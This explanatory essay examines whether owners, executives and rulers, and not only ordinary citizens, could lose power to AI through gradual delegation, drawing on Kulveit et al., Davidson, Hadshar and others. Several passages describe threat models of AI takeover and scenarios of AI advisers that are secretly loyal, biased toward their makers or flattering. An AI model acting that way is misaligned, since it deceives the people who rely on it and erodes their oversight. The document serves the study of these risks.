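# Why owners and rulers may lose power to AI alongside ordinary citizens

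## What it means to hold power when AI makes the decisions

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. A company lets an AI system plan its purchases, a ministry lets one draft its rules, and each choice may be sensible on its own. Many writers on the subject think ordinary citizens could lose power this way. They disagree about elites, the large owners, chief executives, heads of state and senior officials who hold the most formal power. Elites might gain the power that citizens lose, or competition might push them to hand over so much to AI that they lose power too.

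### Why citizens have leverage

Governments and employers depend on ordinary people. Workers produce goods, and taxes on their wages fund ministries and armies. Soldiers and police carry out orders, and everyone else mostly complies with rules that no state could enforce on the whole population at once. Citizens can withhold this cooperation by striking, emigrating, or refusing to fire on a crowd. A ruler who knows this has a reason to treat them decently, and also to pay for schools and hospitals, since healthy and educated people produce more. Elections also depend partly on this cooperation, because a president who cancels one still needs officers and clerks who will go along.

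When AI does people's work, their threat to stop working carries less weight. A government that lives off a few automated companies resembles an oil state, whose rulers can collect revenue without much help from the population. If machines also do the fighting and policing, rulers need not fear mutinies or strikes, and a dictatorship could last indefinitely, according to *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 forum post by a researcher who signs as GideonF. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the effect on public budgets in countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 percent but shifts income towards the more lightly taxed capital. If public services grow with demand, automating more of the public sector worsens the budget in all but two EU member states, because the lost tax base outweighs the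 savings. The model assumes full employment, so any job losses would add to the pressure on budgets. This pressure doesn't by itself make the public powerless, but it suggests that finance ministers will need to please the owners of capital. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts much of the wider argument but accepts that once citizens' labour has no economic value, power may pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials.

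### Where the power could go

A small elite may keep control while everyone else loses it, which writers call power concentration. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, describes a version in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, and presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

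Another possibility is that AI systems end up with the power. Leaders would keep their titles and legal rights, but using those rights would harm them more than they could bear. In one of GideonF's scenarios, the owners of automated firms can switch off their AI at any time but never do, because rivals would overtake them. Perhaps nobody would hold the power, though. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts.

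Delegation may also stay limited, so that nobody loses control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much an AI system does without its user, whatever its abilities. Even a very capable system can be made to ask before each step. Restraint is therefore technically possible, but a firm that restrains its AI may not survive competition from one that does not. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues for a similar conclusion on the grounds that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But citizens may find these powers harder to use once nobody needs their labour, so the argument partly assumes what is in dispute.

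The outcomes can also happen in sequence. GideonF describes how power could first become concentrated in a few people, who then hand it to AI, for example because they trust it more than any human successor or want to lock in their values after they die.

### A chief executive and her purchasing plans

Suppose the chief executive of a manufacturer uses an AI system to plan purchases. Every week it proposes what to buy, from whom and at what price, and she must approve each order before it goes out. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf a delegate should act, and the AI is her delegate. If the AI does what she wants, it is aligned with her, but it might still work against her shareholders, for whom she is herself a delegate, or against the town downstream of the factory. We therefore need to say whom an AI is aligned with when we call it "aligned".

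The company's rules give her formal authority, the legal right to decide. Her approval screen is a veto point, a place in the process where a person can stop or reverse a decision. Effective control is the ability to change what happens when one wants something different, without consequences too severe to accept. If she objects to a supplier that pollutes a river, tells the AI, and next week's orders go elsewhere, she has effective control, even if she never reads the plans. If dropping the supplier would halt production for six months because nobody left in the firm knows how to buy parts, she still has formal authority but little effective control.

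Economists studied this gap long before anyone delegated to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of a principal who can always overrule her agent and often does not. She learns what the available projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something far worse. His favourite brings her on average a fraction α of B, where α measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her own study, she can therefore expect

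E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

In an invented example with the purchasing AI as the agent, the executive has time to understand one plan in twenty (E = 0.05), and the AI nearly always knows the options (e = 0.99). The AI's choice then prevails about 94 percent of the time. If α is 0.9, she still gets roughly 90 percent of the best possible profit. If α is only 0.5, she gets 52 percent, which is still more than the 5 percent she would earn by acting only on the plans she had studied herself. So she has good reason to approve almost everything, even if the AI's interests match hers rather badly. Overload and urgency make this worse because they leave her less time to study the plans.

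In the model, optimists and pessimists about elites differ over α, which measures how closely the agent's interests match the owner's. If α equals 1, an AI that decides everything leaves the owner as well off as if she had decided with full knowledge. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, however. Their agent is a person who cares about perks and a career, whereas an AI's interests, if it can be said to have any, might drift from the owner's through faulty training or because its vendor earns a commission. Once she stops checking the AI's decisions, she may not find out that α has fallen.

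Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the AI for help. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The chief executive is an approver, a role for which they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the problems designers have yet to solve.

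### Task, means and aim

How much power an owner gives away also depends on what she delegates. She may delegate only the task, picking the supplier and the price herself and having the AI send the order. She may delegate the means, asking for steel of a certain grade at the lowest cost and letting the AI find the supplier, negotiate and decide when to buy. Or she may delegate the aim, letting the AI decide whether the firm should prioritize low cost or secure supply, or whether it should keep making things out of steel.

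Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and a person can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. In their example, a delivery company sets the routes while its drivers decide how to handle the truck and the parcels. The company is still in control even though it does not steer. By the same reasoning, an executive who delegates every task, including decisions about how to do it, may remain fully in control of her firm, provided that she still sets the aim and it still determines what happens.

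Much depends on that proviso. Chin and colleagues require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate goals that fit the higher ones. An executive whose only reports come from the purchasing AI has handed over the sensing as well as the means. The choice of means can also determine the aim. If the AI signs ten-year steel contracts to get a low price, it has obeyed her instruction but has also, in effect, decided what the firm will make for the next decade. She may also be free to choose any aim when only one would keep the firm solvent. The separation between means and aims seems unlikely to last long unless someone has the job of monitoring it.

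### What counts as disempowerment

Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Power-over is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales derives three ways of losing power from this distinction. People suffer domination when someone holds illegitimate power over them (a basketball coach whose players consent to the training does not dominate them). They suffer incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

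Bales argues that AI could gain power without humans losing it, because only power-over always comes at someone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so power-to, while the patients gain too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power-to. An AI that finds cheaper steel becomes more capable, and so does the executive. Bales argues that getting from powerful AI to radically disempowered humans requires further claims, including that some systems will have goals of vast scale and duration, that humans will fail to control those goals, and that force will work better than trade for AI. Bales regards the existing arguments for such claims as speculative.

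This scepticism applies less to gradual disempowerment than it might appear to, because Bales's subject is takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. In two footnotes, Bales allows that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people even though none of them aims to. That possibility is largely what gradual disempowerment describes, but Bales sets it aside as needing a paper of its own.

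Under Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, humanity keeps its influence as long as humans play a central role in the decisions, and "the dictatorial whims of a single human" would count. Humanity would therefore still be enfranchised under a dictator with perfectly obedient AI, even though almost no one else would have a say. Two people could agree on every fact about such a world and still disagree about whether "humans" have lost power, so it helps to specify which humans are meant.

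Losses of power also differ in depth. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence over events shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or protection. Bales imagines an extreme case of relative loss, in which humans flourish on Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy, and concedes that some would not call it disempowerment. Elites may find relative loss harder to resist, because an owner whose shares have risen tenfold has little reason to complain that she no longer understands what the company does. Absolute loss would require more, such as courts that stop enforcing her property rights.

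*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating decisions to it does not qualify. For example, an executive who depends on AI for purchasing but could hire and train human buyers within a year is not permanently disempowered.

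### Whether people have control now

Anyone who warns of losing control assumes that somebody has it. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, David Manheim objected that writers on the subject define control poorly and only implicitly. In the extreme case, control might mean that whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. Manheim thought it a bit overstated to say that humanity has even this kind of control, and the claim fails when agreement is less than unanimous. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to turn off a datacentre and stop running an AI model, legal protections and procedures keep them from reliably making it happen. Even a supermajority cannot do it reliably, and certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and a few people already hold much of the power. Manheim concluded that a critic could reasonably say that the trend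 is old and that AI has had little to do with it so far.

Another commenter thought the last point had been wrong in recent years, and for longer if one counts all the technologies that model people and help turn money into influence. Someone else objected that a supermajority that cared enough could get its way in the United States, because Congress would pass a law. On this view, when majorities fail today, it is because other humans outweigh them, and humans collectively are still in charge.

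The last reply seems right, but it concedes most of Manheim's point. Any claim that AI will take control from people has to be measured against the control they have now. Ordinary citizens have little, and what they have is slow, indirect and dependent on the cooperation of people with more power. Chin and colleagues also complain about missing definitions, and they answer that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. That removes some of the difficulty, but it doesn't change how little control ordinary citizens start with. Manheim's objection has much less force for elites. The majority in Manheim's example cannot get the datacentre turned off, but the chief executive of the company that runs it probably can, within a day, so she has much more control to lose.

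## The case that elites lose control too

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025), makes the best-developed argument that even this chief executive could lose her control. The team, which includes the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud, posted the paper in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version that year. In this scenario, AI improves step by step, people adopt it because it works, and eventually nobody, rich or poor, can steer events. The argument assumes no sudden leap in what AI can do and no conspiracy among machines.

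### From citizens to elites

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures respond to what people do and mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
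3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI will make it easier to collect those rewards, and the harm will grow.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If they all drift, humans may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to feed and protect themselves.

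Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have leverage today because they are needed. The authors think people underrate this leverage because no society has ever been without it.

On their own, these claims explain the fall of ordinary citizens better than the fall of elites. A president's power depends on officers and officials who carry out orders, not on the economy's need for the president's labour, and AI might carry out those orders more faithfully. The argument's conclusion covers all humans, including presidents, so it needs further premises about competition. An organisation that lets AI make more of its decisions does better than one that doesn't. The AI's work then becomes too fast and intricate for anyone to follow, and human approval turns into a formality. A leader who insists on following it anyway loses the market, the war or the job to someone who doesn't. *Position* concludes that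 people who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually displace those who resist it.

Given this premise about displacement, leaders may lose control even if they want to keep it. Every chief executive in an industry may want to stay in charge, but if those who act on that wish go out of business, the industry will eventually consist of firms whose executives did not. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Duvenaud made a similar point about a civilisation in which everybody loves humans and would prefer to empower them. Even there, once machines operate better than surgeons, a hospital that puts a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible.

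### What pushes companies to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms, and competitive pressure is the most familiar. AI systems may come to choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers can, so a company whose managers check each choice would fall behind. Suppose a purchasing AI can respond to a drop in the steel price within seconds, but the chief executive takes two days to approve the order. A rival that doesn't require approval gets the cheap steel first, so keeping the veto costs her money even if she never rejects an order.

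A firm can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a good human buyer takes years to train and can handle only so many suppliers. The firm can therefore run a hundred extra negotiations cheaply, but its chief executive has no more hours to review them.

The paper calls another incentive a governance gap. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for human staff and follow safety rules, while few comparable costs apply to AI. A firm might therefore replace an employee who handles purchasing with an AI system that is no better at the job.

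The fourth incentive is disinvestment from human skills, which can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. Young people avoid a profession that looks doomed, and firms stop training for it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that investors will ask why they should put money into human capital, and into institutions designed around people, when automated alternatives pay better. This matters for elites because if nobody has trained as a buyer for a decade, a chief executive can't go back to human buyers, even if the AI turns out worse than she hoped.

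Together these incentives make it likely that firms will delegate tasks and means to AI, but they don't obviously force an owner to let AI decide what the company is for. The best reply is that competition also narrows the choice of aims. If only firms that reinvest everything in growth survive, the owner's right to prefer something else is worth little. Duvenaud expects civilisation to end up with something like "growth for growth's sake", an outcome that nobody chose.

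### What pushes governments to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for states to adopt AI. A government that keeps people in its military and economic planning may fall behind a rival that replaces them with AI. AI can also run an administration more cheaply, and it gives a government new ways to monitor citizens and influence what they do.

Duvenaud supports the point about competition with a story about Prussia, which he takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He told 80,000 Hours that in the 1700s, armies of musketeers were becoming more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, and they required a better-educated population. The Prussian elites did not want to empower their subjects, but military competition forced them to. If competition once forced rulers to invest in their people, it might later force them to stop. However, Prussia's kings kept their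 throne until 1918, so the example is better evidence that competition changes how elites rule than that it removes them.

Duvenaud also expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice. At first this would probably improve government, since good politicians already rely on advisers and a better-advised politician may represent voters better. But when voters want to change course, candidates will promise to protect jobs and keep humans involved, then find once in office that they have no workable way to slow automation. Even a prime minister would then have little effective control over automation policy, despite having formal authority over it.

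Competition could also turn governments against their own citizens. Duvenaud fears that competitive pressure will force any party in office to disempower the population, more than he fears one party seizing power for good. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people have no job and plenty of time to protest, a state that tolerates as much civil disobedience as today's democracies do will collapse, so it will restrict protest whether or not its leaders want to. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that geopolitical competition would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to do this, particularly while citizens still had wealth and an interest in defending their rights. At a conference that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker presented work in which rivalry between states reduces spending on their citizens' welfare. Another researcher replied with a model in which exactly two powers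 can reach a stable situation where both keep spending heavily on welfare. The number of serious competitors may therefore matter more than whether states compete at all.

Surveillance and automated policing fit awkwardly into the case that elites lose power, because they strengthen a ruler against the population, which is a reason to expect power concentration. They weaken the ruler only if the ruler also loses control of the machinery. When Wiblin asked whether a political elite might eventually hand control to AI, Duvenaud said yes, and compared it to the way British monarchs gradually lost power, but added that this was not the "headline story". He was worried about a state that no longer needs its citizens, whoever runs it. *Gradual Disempowerment* develops the fall of elites less than the fall of citizens, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes roughly this criticism.

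### Why one institution may not rescue another

When markets produce a bad result, people usually expect the state to correct it. When the state misbehaves, they look to voters, the press and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these corrections will work, because replacing people with AI weakens all three systems at once. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping opinion. The friendlier rules that result bring them more profit to spend the same way.

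Kulveit and colleagues also describe a "shifted burden", in which using one system to protect people from another makes them more dependent on the protecting system. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen an income. Households would then get their income from the state instead of employers, and the state would get its revenue from a few AI companies instead of millions of workers. This works as long as the state cares about its citizens, which it would have less reason to do. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that politics in such a country could become a permanent fight over shares. People who cannot raise their income by working can raise it only by persuading the government that their group deserves more.

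A leader who wanted to restrain AI would also depend on it. Taxes on AI companies would pay for the army and the citizens' incomes, so slowing those companies down would mean cutting one or the other. Public opinion might not help either. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but gave way after many users who had become attached to it protested. Duvenaud cites this as a small example of a cultural force that nobody planned. It did shift power from the executives of a leading AI company to their customers, but he says himself that it was not disempowerment, since users wanted the model and got it.

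The shifted burden is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that every remedy must fail. Duvenaud himself mentions Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing its oil wealth, and contrasts it with Saudi Arabia, where the recipients of oil money have little room for political manoeuvre. Neither case does much to support the claim about elites, since oil made Saudi rulers less dependent on their subjects and left them firmly in charge. That claim has to rest on the fact that AI, unlike oil, can make decisions.

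### Why no AI has to seek power

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each AI may serve its principal well, and the harm comes from how the principals' interests combine. Most stories about AI takeover instead involve a system that wants power and takes it. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of online video. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know that it is clickbait, but a maker who switches to long educational films loses the audience. If each maker had a perfectly obedient AI, it would help them produce better clickbait.

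One company's AI cuts costs as instructed, so its rival tells its own AI to cut costs further, and both firms drop the human checks that slow them down. An inspector who examined each AI system would find nothing wrong with it. The authors therefore say that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend will not be enough.

One objection is that an AI that truly served a leader would warn the leader of this danger. Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope. Such warnings might fail, because knowing about a danger doesn't always help people avoid it. Many people saw the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it contributed to the problem. Companies grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone involved has watched it happen elsewhere. Duvenaud adds that governments may deny citizens AI that fully serves them, since it could help them organise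 a protest or a coup. That would give elites an advantage, however, because governments would have better AI advisers than citizens.

The argument does not depend on a power-seeking AI, but Duvenaud doesn't expect a future without one. He thinks the most likely course is that gradual disempowerment continues until much of the military is automated and people understand less of what their government does. Then somebody takes over quickly, perhaps because alignment fails or through a coup. If people lead the coup, power ends up concentrated in their hands. The gradual process may therefore matter to elites mainly because it makes them easier to overthrow.

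### A bargain that leaders might accept knowingly

Leaders might also give up control knowingly, rather than being outcompeted or failing to notice the loss. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a critic of the paper, tried to build the best version of its argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. The AI doesn't seek power, but it doesn't fully serve its users either. People deploy it to gain an advantage over other people. Each deployment increases the user's share of what humans control but reduces the total. The people deploying it come to justify this by saying they don't care what happens in twenty years.

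An example with invented numbers shows why a ruler might go along with this. Two rulers control 50 units of resources each. If one delegates heavily to such an AI and the other holds back, the delegator ends up with 60 units, the other has 20, and 20 slip out of human control. If both delegate, each is left with 30 and 40 slip away. Each ruler does better by delegating whatever the other does, getting 60 rather than 50 if the other holds back and 30 rather than 20 if the other delegates. Both might therefore delegate even if they understand that each would have kept 50 had neither done so.

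Even without a rival, a ruler may hand power to AI if he expects to lose control only late in life or after his death. A seventy-year-old who expects delegation to bring three decades of wealth and power before any loss of control gives up little in his own lifetime, but the decision is terrible for citizens and for his grandchildren.

How tempting the bargain is depends on when the ruler would lose control. A selfish ruler has good reason to refuse if that would happen within a few years, or if he expects to live much longer than people do now. Some developers of advanced AI hope it will stop ageing. The bargain also assumes that the ruler doesn't mind who governs after him, which is not true of most founders of dynasties. Still, it explains how well-informed leaders could lose control even if nobody deceived them.

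### Earlier and parallel versions

The idea is older than the paper, and Kulveit and colleagues quote several predecessors. In the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which society gets better at pursuing what it can measure, such as reported profits, and loses the ability to pursue what people care about. Andrew Critch later imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and gradually use up resources that humans need to live. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included this story in a 2023 survey of AI risks. Critch's story is closer to the later paper because the harm comes from how the companies interact, whereas Christiano's starts from AI that pursues the wrong targets.

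Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* on the "erosion of control". Two of them belonged to the elite themselves. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI. The paper describes a self-reinforcing process in which AI systems start with emails and administrative chores and go on to supervise departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. People lose the skills to take back the work, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid, so nobody does it. Governments cannot withdraw AI from their armies either, because an army without it would be outmatched. Humans end up with a marginal role in their own economy through many small decisions, each of which saved time or money.

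This passage is short and offers no measurements, and the rest of the paper presupposes governments that can still make decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues go on to advise states on how to deter their rivals, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and stay competitive, and their advice includes adopting AI-enabled weapons. They evidently think erosion can be managed, or at least that it will be slow enough for governments to act first.

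In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) addresses governments most directly. He argues that if humanity loses control to AI, the United States government loses control of the United States, the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China, and the governments of India, France, Brazil and Russia lose control of their countries too. He concludes that AI companies are taking part, intentionally or not, in the potential overthrow of the world's governments, including their own, and that the overthrow could happen within years.

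Aguirre describes how leaders could gradually lose control to AI while getting what they want. A chief executive whose competitors use highly capable AI gets an AI adviser too, and so does a military commander whose enemy has one. The advice is repeatedly good. The systems achieve the leaders' goals by means the leaders do not understand, until the leaders do little more than click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre calls this the more positive version and expects reality to mix it with cases in which uncontrolled AI takes power for itself.

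The statement about governments follows from its premise, since governments consist of people, but it adds no evidence that humanity will lose control. Aguirre expects that loss partly because of competitive pressure and partly because he believes nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably obedient or caring. Someone who thinks obedience is achievable can agree that governments would lose control if humanity did, and still expect neither to lose it. The statement may work better as an appeal to self-interest, because officials who regard AI as a source of national power have a reason to listen when told that they might lose their own power.

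### How likely Duvenaud thinks the bad outcome is

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that his probability of doom is 70 to 80 percent. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100. This would include a future in which people are not literally dead but have been forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. It would also include one in which competition replaces humanity with something "relatively interesting", because Duvenaud counts the death of his family and most other people as a disaster whatever comes next.

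Wiblin had asked Duvenaud to divide the figure between sudden and gradual loss of control, but he gave only the total, so it is not an estimate of how likely gradual disempowerment is, let alone how likely elites are to lose power that way. The figure also depends heavily on his values. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5 or 10 percent if he thought a flourishing world of competing non-human beings was a good outcome. The remaining risk would be that a single stable power takes over and gets its values mostly wrong. That power could be a group of people, in which case some of the elite would have kept control.

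Most of the 70 to 80 percent thus comes from Duvenaud's belief that competition will beat any attempt to control it. The argument that elites will lose control too depends on the same belief. Duvenaud's main evidence is that empires have repeatedly tried to lock in their values and have always failed. When Wiblin pressed him, Duvenaud said his intuitions were very weak and nobody should take his answer on this question very seriously.

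## The case that elites keep control

Some critics accept that AI will do almost all the work but still expect a few people to stay in charge. Others think people will keep much of the work because someone has to supervise the machines. Both groups doubt that competition will take power from everyone, but their premises differ, so evidence against one view may not weaken the other.

### A few dozen people with good advice

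In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson grants much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about citizens but doubts that elites would lose power too. He expects AI to be dominated by a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few companies, controlled by dozens of people in total. To lose power, these people would have to compete so fiercely, or let a changing culture influence them so much, that they gave up the power they were competing for. Davidson asks why they would do that if their AI does what they want and can warn them that they are heading for disaster.

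The argument needs four premises:

- A few dozen people control the states and companies that matter, so they could change course if they agreed to.
- The AI is aligned with these people, and not just with the organisations they lead.
- They can get truthful advice from it about where their decisions are leading, and they act on that advice.
- Their wish to keep power is stronger than the pressure to compete.

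Davidson complains that Kulveit and colleagues discuss competition too abstractly for anyone to judge how strong it is. He would like examples of things that harm people but that competition would strongly reward, such as ceasing to grow food, with some estimate of the reward. When he tries to think of examples himself, the pressure doesn't seem strong enough to overcome leaders' aligned AI, formal authority and great wealth. He adds that in the worst case leaders could stay in a bunker, or have their brains scanned, while their AI delegates fight, and later take control of what the delegates have won. But this fallback depends entirely on alignment, because delegates that had just won a war would have to hand everything to leaders who had taken no part in the fighting.

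The premise about advice is open to doubt. A commenter on Davidson's post agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers now. Davidson replied that AI advisers seemed more likely to give enough warning of a future in which everybody dies than of one that is much worse than it could have been. Elites could therefore get good warnings of absolute disempowerment but poor warnings of relative disempowerment.

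Davidson also described how truthful advice might disappear even if companies knew how to build truthful AI. In his scenario, customers prefer flattery, so companies sell AI that flatters. They don't want to admit this, even internally, so their own executives end up using it too. Davidson thought this story coherent but not very threatening, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Employees would also want honest models, and a company could keep some for internal use. These points are reasonable for companies but apply less well to a ruler who already punishes officials for bad news and can choose an AI that won't report it.

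Davidson argues that timing favours the leaders. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, whereas a gradual loss of power would give people years to study the problem and AI to help them resist it. He concludes that most work on gradual loss of power can wait. This is true only if people keep the means to respond, including their skills, for as long as the problem lasts.

### What the tenfold estimate covers

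Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if the technical problem of alignment is solved. He guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He doesn't say how likely those outcomes are, but if their chance were 30 percent, the chance of everyone losing power despite aligned AI would be 3 percent. He had spent a couple of days on the subject and called his notes very rough, so the estimate is best read as showing which danger he would work on first.

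The ratio also covers less than it seems to. If AI is somewhat misaligned and competition makes people use it anyway, any resulting loss of power counts as a misalignment catastrophe, which is on the other side of the comparison. Someone could accept the ratio and still think elites will probably lose control, if they expect alignment to be only partly solved. Davidson doubts that such a halfway state would last but doesn't rule it out.

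### Roger's request for a story

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in an online exchange with one of the paper's authors. The author had said that he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what theirs do. Roger agreed, but pointed out that shareholders still get the profits. He therefore expected AI-run companies to make their owners rich, and asked what else would have to go wrong for the owners to lose as well.

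Roger asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible. It should end with power held by AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than by shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, while the remaining people slowly starve. He could not work out how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

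Before Roger asked for the story, the paper's author had already argued that serious disempowerment could occur without any of Roger's assumptions about the world failing completely, and that trouble would probably start with rights for AI. If AI systems can own property, wealth can go to them instead of to people. This answers part of the question but doesn't give the story Roger asked for. A commenter on Davidson's post defended the argument by comparing it to predicting that a chess master will beat you without knowing which moves the master will play. But we can predict that because masters have beaten amateurs in so many games. Nobody has yet seen a civilisation's leaders lose power to AI, so a plausible account of how it could happen would be very useful.

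Roger's request is hard to meet, though, because the story has to end in starvation, which is absolute disempowerment. Elites could lose most of their influence over events while remaining comfortable. Davidson's own story, in which companies and rival blocs deploy AI that only partly serves its users, comes closest to meeting the request, but it relies on misalignment. Roger said that his position was very far from airtight.

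### How a few people could end up in charge

In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar describes how power could collect in a few hands. Large projects currently need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Employers have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable, whereas a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to convince anybody. Hadshar added in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours that money would also buy labour much faster. People are slow to raise and hard to organise efficiently beyond a certain number, and she expects neither limit to apply to AI.

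Hadshar thinks several processes could work together. A group might seize an institution, perhaps with military AI that is secretly loyal to it. The group might also become so rich that the government depends on it for revenue. Most people might lose track of what is happening, either because AI develops too fast or because their AI advisers favour the companies that built them. Someone who controls the news will find it easier to get rich or seize power, and a rich group can buy influence over what people hear.

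In her invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize the council openly, but they don't bother because their systems already draft most proposals and control what the other members see.

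Elections would continue in such a country. Hadshar told Qureshi that small groups within the parties would choose the candidates, increasingly using biased AI from the big technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer voters the best handouts, and voters would go along with it because they were getting richer. A few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hadshar describes a slow process, but in her account people direct it. When Qureshi asked whether deliberate bad actors were more worrying than structural forces, Hadshar tentatively said yes and thought we would probably get that world. But the president in the scenario, who belongs to the elite just as the executives do, loses effective control over policy. Hadshar points out that most powerful people today would lose if one small group won. Her account therefore supports the claim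 that *some* humans keep control, but not that a typical minister or chief executive would.

The scenario also assumes that Apex's executives know what their AI is doing. Less advanced models cannot detect that the council's systems favour Apex. If those systems began to favour something else, the executives would have to learn this from other AI they had built. Hadshar mentions that fear of misalignment might make people less willing to try to seize power with AI, since the AI might turn on them.

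### How delegation can increase control

Davidson also questions whether people lose control whenever they hand decisions to AI. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. Handing over decisions could therefore increase people's effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He compares human involvement in big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

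Suppose a health minister wants shorter waits for surgery. Today she issues an instruction, which passes through regional authorities and hospitals with their own priorities, and two years later the waits have hardly changed. If a capable AI that shared her aim ran the system, she might get shorter waits within months. She could then decide that mental health matters more and get improvements there too. She would have more effective control, even though she made fewer decisions.

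In Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition, an executive has to choose between keeping her oversight and keeping up with rivals. With a faithful delegate, she could give up oversight, keep up, and still get what she wants. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AIs make as much money for him as possible, with no oversight. Competition would then remove people from the decisions, but the decisions would still serve those people's aims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, likewise states that deferring to AI is not in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment, though it can create the potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

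The argument assumes a lot about the delegate. It must pursue what the minister wants even in situations that neither of them foresaw, because she has stopped reading the plans and won't correct it. It must remain faithful through every update, or she must be able to tell when it hasn't. When she changes her mind, it must follow her, even if it was making good progress on the old aim. Her wishes must also remain her own. An AI that selects what she reads could lead her to want, and be satisfied with, whatever is easiest to deliver.

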